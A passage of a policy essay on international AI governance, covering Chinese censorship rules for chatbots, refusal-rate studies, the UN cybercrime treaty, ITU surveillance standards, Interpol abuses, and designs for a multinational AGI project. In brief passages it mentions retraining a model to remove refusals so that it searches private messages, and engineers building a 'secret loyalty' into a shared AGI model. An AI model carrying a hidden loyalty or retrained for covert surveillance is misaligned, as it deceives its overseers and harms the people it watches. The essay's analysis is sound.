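Some rules about values apply to the models themselves. Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of twelve values includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. The same rules forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image, so companies can infer that the state does not intend "freedom" to cover such content.

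A technical standard from February 2024 turned this into a test. Companies must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. They must prepare another 500 that it should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent. A company therefore has to build a model that discusses politics in a way the government accepts, because one that refuses the subject altogether would fail.

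In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent. Refusal rates differed more between Chinese and American models than between questions in Chinese and in English, which suggests that censored training data in Chinese was not the only cause. Refusals are easy to count, but a slanted answer may mislead people more than a refusal. Newer models have also replaced those in the study and may behave differently.

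Democratic governments also try to influence what models say. In March 2024, after Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, India advised companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models. Diya treats this as a government using concern about bias to suppress speech. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". The order applies only to government purchases, so it is much milder than the Chinese rules, but it still gives companies that want government contracts a reason to please the president.

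Where governments don't decide which values an AI system should follow, the company that builds it does. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's 2026 constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. According to the lock-in argument, AGI would remove the restraint that human reluctance provides, but a model that followed this instruction would restore some of it.

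But nobody elected the people who wrote these documents. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes whether a model behaves as it should from whether a company has the right to decide how it should behave. He compares the companies to social media platforms, which improved their appeals procedures without explaining why they should govern public speech. He wants recognised public institutions to make the important rules in terms people understand, and he wants people to have a real chance to challenge decisions.

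In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a form of public authorship by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Roughly half of the principles they chose overlapped with Anthropic's own list. This was more open than writing the rules in private, but it left out people in other countries who use the models, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result.

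Abiri's proposal has a problem in dictatorships. He defines legitimacy as people's belief that the power over them is rightful, and a government that controls the press can produce that belief. In China, giving control of models to the institutions the public recognises would mean giving it to the Party. His proposal therefore also needs a test, closer to Buchanan and Keohane's, of whether people could find out the truth and object.

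A global rule could directly set the values that AI models follow. This seems sensible for a few dangers, because no government gains when a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon. Setting the same values for every model on other matters would be a mistake. Countries and religions can reasonably want models that differ on manners, family life or alcohol, and an error in a universal rule would spread to every model. A hostile majority could also rewrite the rule for its own purposes.

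It would be better to limit what governments may do to the models their people use. For example, the rules could require governments to publish every instruction they give to developers and to let people use foreign models, and could forbid them to make chatbots report users for asking political questions. Saudi and Swedish models could still reflect different values under these rules.

The limit could not be absolute, since Germany bans Holocaust denial and most countries ban child abuse images. A suitable test already exists in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on expression only if they are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as protecting other people's rights or public order. Governments would abuse "public order", as they do now, but they would have to defend each restriction in public.

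Breaches of this rule would be far easier to detect than secret surveillance, because anyone with access to a public chatbot can ask it 145 questions. A government that censors chatbots would probably refuse to sign, so democracies would have to apply the rule to themselves first. Companies could refuse to build censored versions for foreign governments, though they would lose some business to Chinese rivals.

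Neither kind of rule would help the people in the domestic case much. The police model there is not a public chatbot, and its values are easy to change. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained an open-weight model from DeepSeek to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. A government's technicians could use the same method for the opposite purpose, retraining a model built to refuse political surveillance so that it would search the messages.

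## Whether a global authority could itself become oppressive

The eighth premise is that a global institution would not do worse harm than it prevents. Authoritarian members could capture a weak institution, meaning they could use it against its purpose, such as by getting foreign police to arrest an exile. A strong institution could oppress people with its own powers, even if no dictatorship joined it. The first danger can be studied because governments have already tried to capture several weak institutions, but nobody has built an institution strong enough to test the second.

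### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian proposal. The Council of Europe already had a treaty on the subject, the Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia had helped to negotiate but refused to join. In December 2019 the General Assembly adopted Russia's resolution to negotiate a new one by 79 votes to 60. Diya argues that such resolutions win support partly because their sponsors present them as opposition to Western dominance, and use respectable terms such as "cybercrime" for measures that also control information. But poorer countries had other reasons to want a treaty. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) reports that Indonesia lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illicit gambling in 2025, and that police can wait months or years for evidence from abroad.

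Russia's draft of the UN cybercrime treaty covered incitement to subversive and "extremist" activity and the use of digital data to mislead people, according to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026). Other governments rejected most of this, and the final text largely follows the Budapest Convention. Iran tried to delete a clause saying that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with Russia and India voting for it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty*. Just Security concludes that the treaty is certainly not the one Russia wanted.

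Critics think the remaining text is still dangerous. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), which 19 organisations signed, objects that governments must share electronic evidence about any offence that carries at least four years in prison under domestic law. Some governments punish criticism that severely. Suppose a government critic flees a country where insulting the president carries five years in prison. Her government could ask the country that holds her email to hand over her messages. That country may refuse a request that is likely to violate her rights, but a friendly government probably would not. EFF, an American digital-rights group, adds that most of the treaty's investigative powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards.

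Defenders of the UN Cybercrime Convention argue that it could help solve crimes. Ghada Waly, who headed the UN's crime office when the treaty opened for signature, called it "a vital tool" in a United Nations press release. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. By December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The three are Vietnam, Qatar and Azerbaijan, all of which Freedom House rates Not Free.

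Governments will discuss a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information using AI. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism and offences involving "historical content", and would extend electronic surveillance. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before they add offences. The Chinese proposal shows how a global rule on an ethical problem of AI could help a government silence people, because its own courts would decide what was false.

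Human Rights Watch and its allies urge states not to join the treaty, while Pavlova and colleagues want democracies to stay involved and propose their own agenda. The record supports taking part in the negotiations, because democracies used them to remove most of Russia's clauses. Ratifying the result is a separate decision. The United States, which has not signed, and a few of its allies hold most of the electronic evidence that investigators need. If they stayed out, the treaty would be less useful to both honest police and persecutors.

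### Facial recognition at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes technical standards that let equipment from different makers work together. Companies can propose these standards, and governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* (2023) describes a standard for facial recognition in visual surveillance proposed by China Telecom, a state-owned company. The draft covered uses such as confirming a suspect's identity, recording employees' attendance and tracking people's movements, but it had no safeguards for privacy or personal data.

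China wanted the ITU to use a fast approval process, meant for purely technical matters, for a draft on face recognition in surveillance systems. The European Commission objected in spring 2020 that the draft had policy implications and needed the slower process. The United States, Canada and Australia supported the objection. In December, at a meeting chaired by a China Telecom employee, 20 EU states and several other countries opposed it again. The ITU's entry for the draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, records that members agreed to stop work in April 2021.

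Brookings (2022), an American think tank, nevertheless warned a year later that only Chinese companies were proposing facial-recognition standards at the ITU, which were on a fast track to wide adoption. That warning does not fit this proposal, which had lost its fast track and then failed. Chinese companies did better with a narrower proposal, the ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022), which Huawei, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua supported and members approved through the faster process.

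Defenders of such work are right that it has legitimate uses. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) notes that a technical standard does not itself commit atrocities, and that facial recognition also unlocks phones and helps find missing people. Western governments and companies have also long used standards bodies to their own advantage. The danger is that a seller can claim UN approval for a system that tracks people, and a ministry with few engineers may accept the claim. China does not control the ITU as a whole. In November 2026, ITU members re-elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as head of the organization with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

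### Interpol's red notices

Interpol, which connects the police forces of 196 countries, shows how governments can misuse an international body against individuals. A red notice asks police worldwide to find someone and hold them for possible extradition, though each country decides whether to make an arrest. Interpol's constitution forbids political activity, but governments have used notices to pursue their critics.

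In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and was a refugee in Australia, when he arrived for his honeymoon. Bahrain had obtained an Interpol red notice against him, contrary to Interpol's policy on refugees. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. China's notice against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur campaigner with German citizenship, caused him trouble at borders for years before Interpol deleted it in 2018.

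Interpol had begun reforms by then. In 2015 it adopted the policy that should have protected al-Araibi, which bars it from issuing notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled. It then set up a team to check requests before publishing notices, and in 2017 new rules made the decisions of its complaints commission binding. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Interpol stopped Russian police from sending arrest requests directly to other members, but did not suspend Russia.

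Critics such as Fair Trials, a British campaign group, pressed for these reforms but still find the checks uneven and the complaints process slow. Copies of deleted notices can also remain in national databases. Defenders reply that Interpol issues more than 10,000 red notices a year, mostly for ordinary crimes, and that excluding abusive governments would also protect murderers who hide in their territory or flee from it. Both sides are probably right, and better checks are more sensible than abolition.

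Interpol cannot arrest anyone, but it did harm because police trusted its lists. An AI body with little power of its own could do similar harm. It might, for example, keep a shared register of people who had tried to build weapons, so that AI companies would refuse to serve them. A government could add its critics to the register, and companies abroad might cut them off without knowing why they were listed.

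### The case for a much stronger authority

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that controlling some technologies might require far more power than any of these bodies has. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

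Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make at home. If one person in a million wanted to use one, a world of eight billion would have 8,000 such people. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, so preventing disaster would require policing that almost never failed. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software searches the recordings, and officers intervene when it finds something suspicious. Other dangerous technologies would tempt states rather than individuals, for example by letting whichever state attacked first win safely. Those would require global governance strong enough to stop any state.

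Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that if a "black ball" exists, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, a world without universal surveillance and strong global governance will probably be destroyed. Bostrom does not recommend building this system now, and he warns that it could enable a lasting tyranny. His conditional claim is hard to fault, but it does not show that AI is a black ball or which kind it would be. The threat of authoritarian governments using AI against other countries resembles his "safe first strike" scenario, and it involves a few governments and very large data centres. It could justify inspecting those data centres, but not surveillance of everyone. Universal surveillance would be necessary only if small groups could cause a catastrophe with models that anyone can download, and if narrower defences, such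 as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could not stop them.

### A tyranny with no neighbours

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many separate states to a world state, despite the risk of war. He wanted those states to form a voluntary league. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. But if AI can read everyone's messages and do the work of officials, a large territory may no longer weaken a government, and the despotism might never collapse.

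Caplan doubts that a dictatorship could be permanent, but he is much more worried about a world government. Rival states have helped to end tyrannies by defeating them, sheltering their opponents and showing their people a better life. Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. In 1989 East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary, which weakened their government. A world tyranny would have no rival to do any of this. Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that such a tyranny would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

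Foreign states also keep tyrannies in power, as the Soviet Union did when its tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. But losing outside pressure could still matter a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance each year of falling under a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 2 percent chance each year of ending. In the long run, the country spends 1/(1 + 2), or a third, of its time under tyranny. Now suppose a well-designed world government has only a 0.2 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, but without rivals that tyranny has only a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending. The world then spends 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, of its time under tyranny. A world government could therefore be less likely to become a tyranny and still lead to more time under one, if the tyranny were much harder to end.

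Few people who want global AI rules want a world government. Caplan's argument hardly applies to an agency that only inspected data centres, because rival states would remain. It applies much more to proposals for a single AGI project, because an institution with the only AGI might have no effective rivals even if the world still had 190 governments.

### One AGI project for the world

The phrase "CERN for AI" refers to the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which member states fund and govern together. Some people who use it want only a shared laboratory for safety research, which would threaten nobody. Others want a joint project to build the most capable models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes further and proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced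 AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that built a global commercial satellite network, and they think AGI will resemble that project more than it resembles physics research. The United States accepted a shared project in 1964 because its company, Comsat, began with about 61 percent of the votes. Other countries joined under interim agreements, and the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped any member's vote at 40 percent. This is a more realistic way to win over a leading power than asking it for equality. But if one government began with such a majority in an AGI project, it might gain decisive power before the terms were renegotiated.

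The members could divide the key that decrypts the finished model so that, for example, any 14 of 20 holders could unlock it together. No single government could then use a stolen encrypted copy. But the model has to be decrypted to run, and the chips it runs on would be in some country's territory. Soldiers from that country could seize the building while the model was running, or its engineers could have built a secret loyalty into the model during training. A great power would therefore be a dangerous host, while a small neutral country might be unable to defend the site.

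Since just over half of all countries are autocracies by V-Dem's count, a project with universal membership and equal votes could begin with an authoritarian majority. A club of democracies would start out safer, but its members could change after they join. Suppose it has ten members, and each has an independent 2 percent chance every year of becoming authoritarian and staying that way. Each then has a 33 percent chance of being authoritarian after 20 years. If the members have equal votes, the chance that at least six of them, a majority, are authoritarian by then is only about 8 percent. If one member holds a majority of the votes, the chance of authoritarian control is that member's 33 percent. The 8 percent figure is probably too low, because countries can influence each other's politics.

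Requiring 14 of 20 votes would let seven democracies block a harmful use of the AGI, but it would also let seven authoritarian members block a helpful one or demand something in return for their consent. Members could expel a country that turned authoritarian, but they would have to agree on when that had happened, and if a majority had already turned authoritarian, it could expel the democracies instead.

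### What the safeguards cost

A narrow mandate limits what anyone can gain by capturing an institution. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI inspectorate could similarly have authority only over computing clusters above a certain size, and not over speech. But it would not address other harms, including everything in the domestic case. Mandates can also grow, as Russia's plans for the cybercrime protocol show, so the rules for changing a mandate matter as much as its wording.

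Under divided control, different bodies inspect, judge and punish, so no single body can do all three. This slows decisions and makes it more likely that the authority will fail to act. If five bodies must approve a penalty and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, all five will approve only about 33 percent of the time. A great power that needs only a few months to turn a lead in AI into dominance could benefit from the delay.

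If a global authority publishes its decisions, outsiders can spot abuse. Much of the controversy over the ITU proposals began when the *Financial Times* obtained leaked documents, and scrutiny should not depend on leaks. But a full report on a dangerous model could teach others how to misuse it, and publishing evidence from spies may expose them. Institutions can publish the reasons for a decision and withhold technical details for a fixed period, though withholding information can also hide mistakes.

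Judicial review would let people challenge an institution that wronged them. In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to terrorism, and governments froze his assets without letting him answer the evidence. The EU's highest court annulled the European measure against him in 2008, but let the freeze continue for a few months. The Council then created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and removed Kadi from the list in 2012. The case shows that even a body without its own police can seriously harm a person, and that an outside court can force reform. But the remedy took 11 years, and judges can do little if governments withhold secret evidence from them.

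Expiry dates force members to decide whether they still want an institution, but they can also let a single member with a veto end it. Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea this way by vetoing its renewal. Letting a majority renew an institution's powers would avoid that problem, though an authoritarian majority could then keep renewing them. Members can also remove an expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

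The right to leave is central to Kant's voluntary league and also matters to libertarians. The essayist kolaking, for example, objects that permanent international bureaucracies have "no shareholders, no profit test, and no exit", and wants markets to manage AI instead. Markets would not stop a government from misusing AI at home, where the police are the customer, but the worry about exit is sound. However, offenders can leave too. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A member that left an AGI project with a copy of the model could become a rival, while one that had to leave without it would be at the mercy of the remaining members.

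Members could also limit monitoring to how much compute a cluster uses and keep the content of the work private, which would make the inspectorate much less useful to a spy or a censor. But inspectors could not then tell a medical project from a military one. Whoever controls the monitoring equipment might later add new functions, so members would need to be able to check its code and remove the equipment.

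### Strength and restraint

An authority that could force a great power to stop training a model could also coerce almost any smaller country. Safeguards reduce the risk of abuse, but most do so by making the authority slower or easier to block, which also helps anyone who breaks its rules.

| Type of authority | Could it restrain the great power? | Could it stop the surveillance in the domestic case? | What could happen if it went wrong? |
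|---|---|---|---|
| Forum that writes standards | No | No | It lends respectability to surveillance |
| Inspectorate for large clusters, with penalties left to members | Perhaps, if other great powers take part | No | It leaks secrets or helps cut a disfavoured country off from chips |
| Sole developer of AGI | Probably, if the great power gives up its own project | Perhaps, by threatening the government | Whoever controls it dominates everyone else |
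| World police with universal monitoring | Yes | Yes | It represses everyone, with nowhere to flee |

The inspectorate has the best balance for the external case. It would have no AGI, chips or soldiers of its own, and would depend on members to withhold chips or impose sanctions. If it became abusive, members could stop cooperating. They could also stop when they found a penalty too expensive to impose, so this arrangement might well fail against a determined great power. It would still be better than creating one monopoly on AGI to prevent another, unless a single country would otherwise very probably dominate the world.

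The domestic case has no similar balance. To find 70 chips and check their use, an authority would need the right to enter almost any office in any country. Its inspectors could also gain access to the private messages of the 50 million people they were trying to protect.
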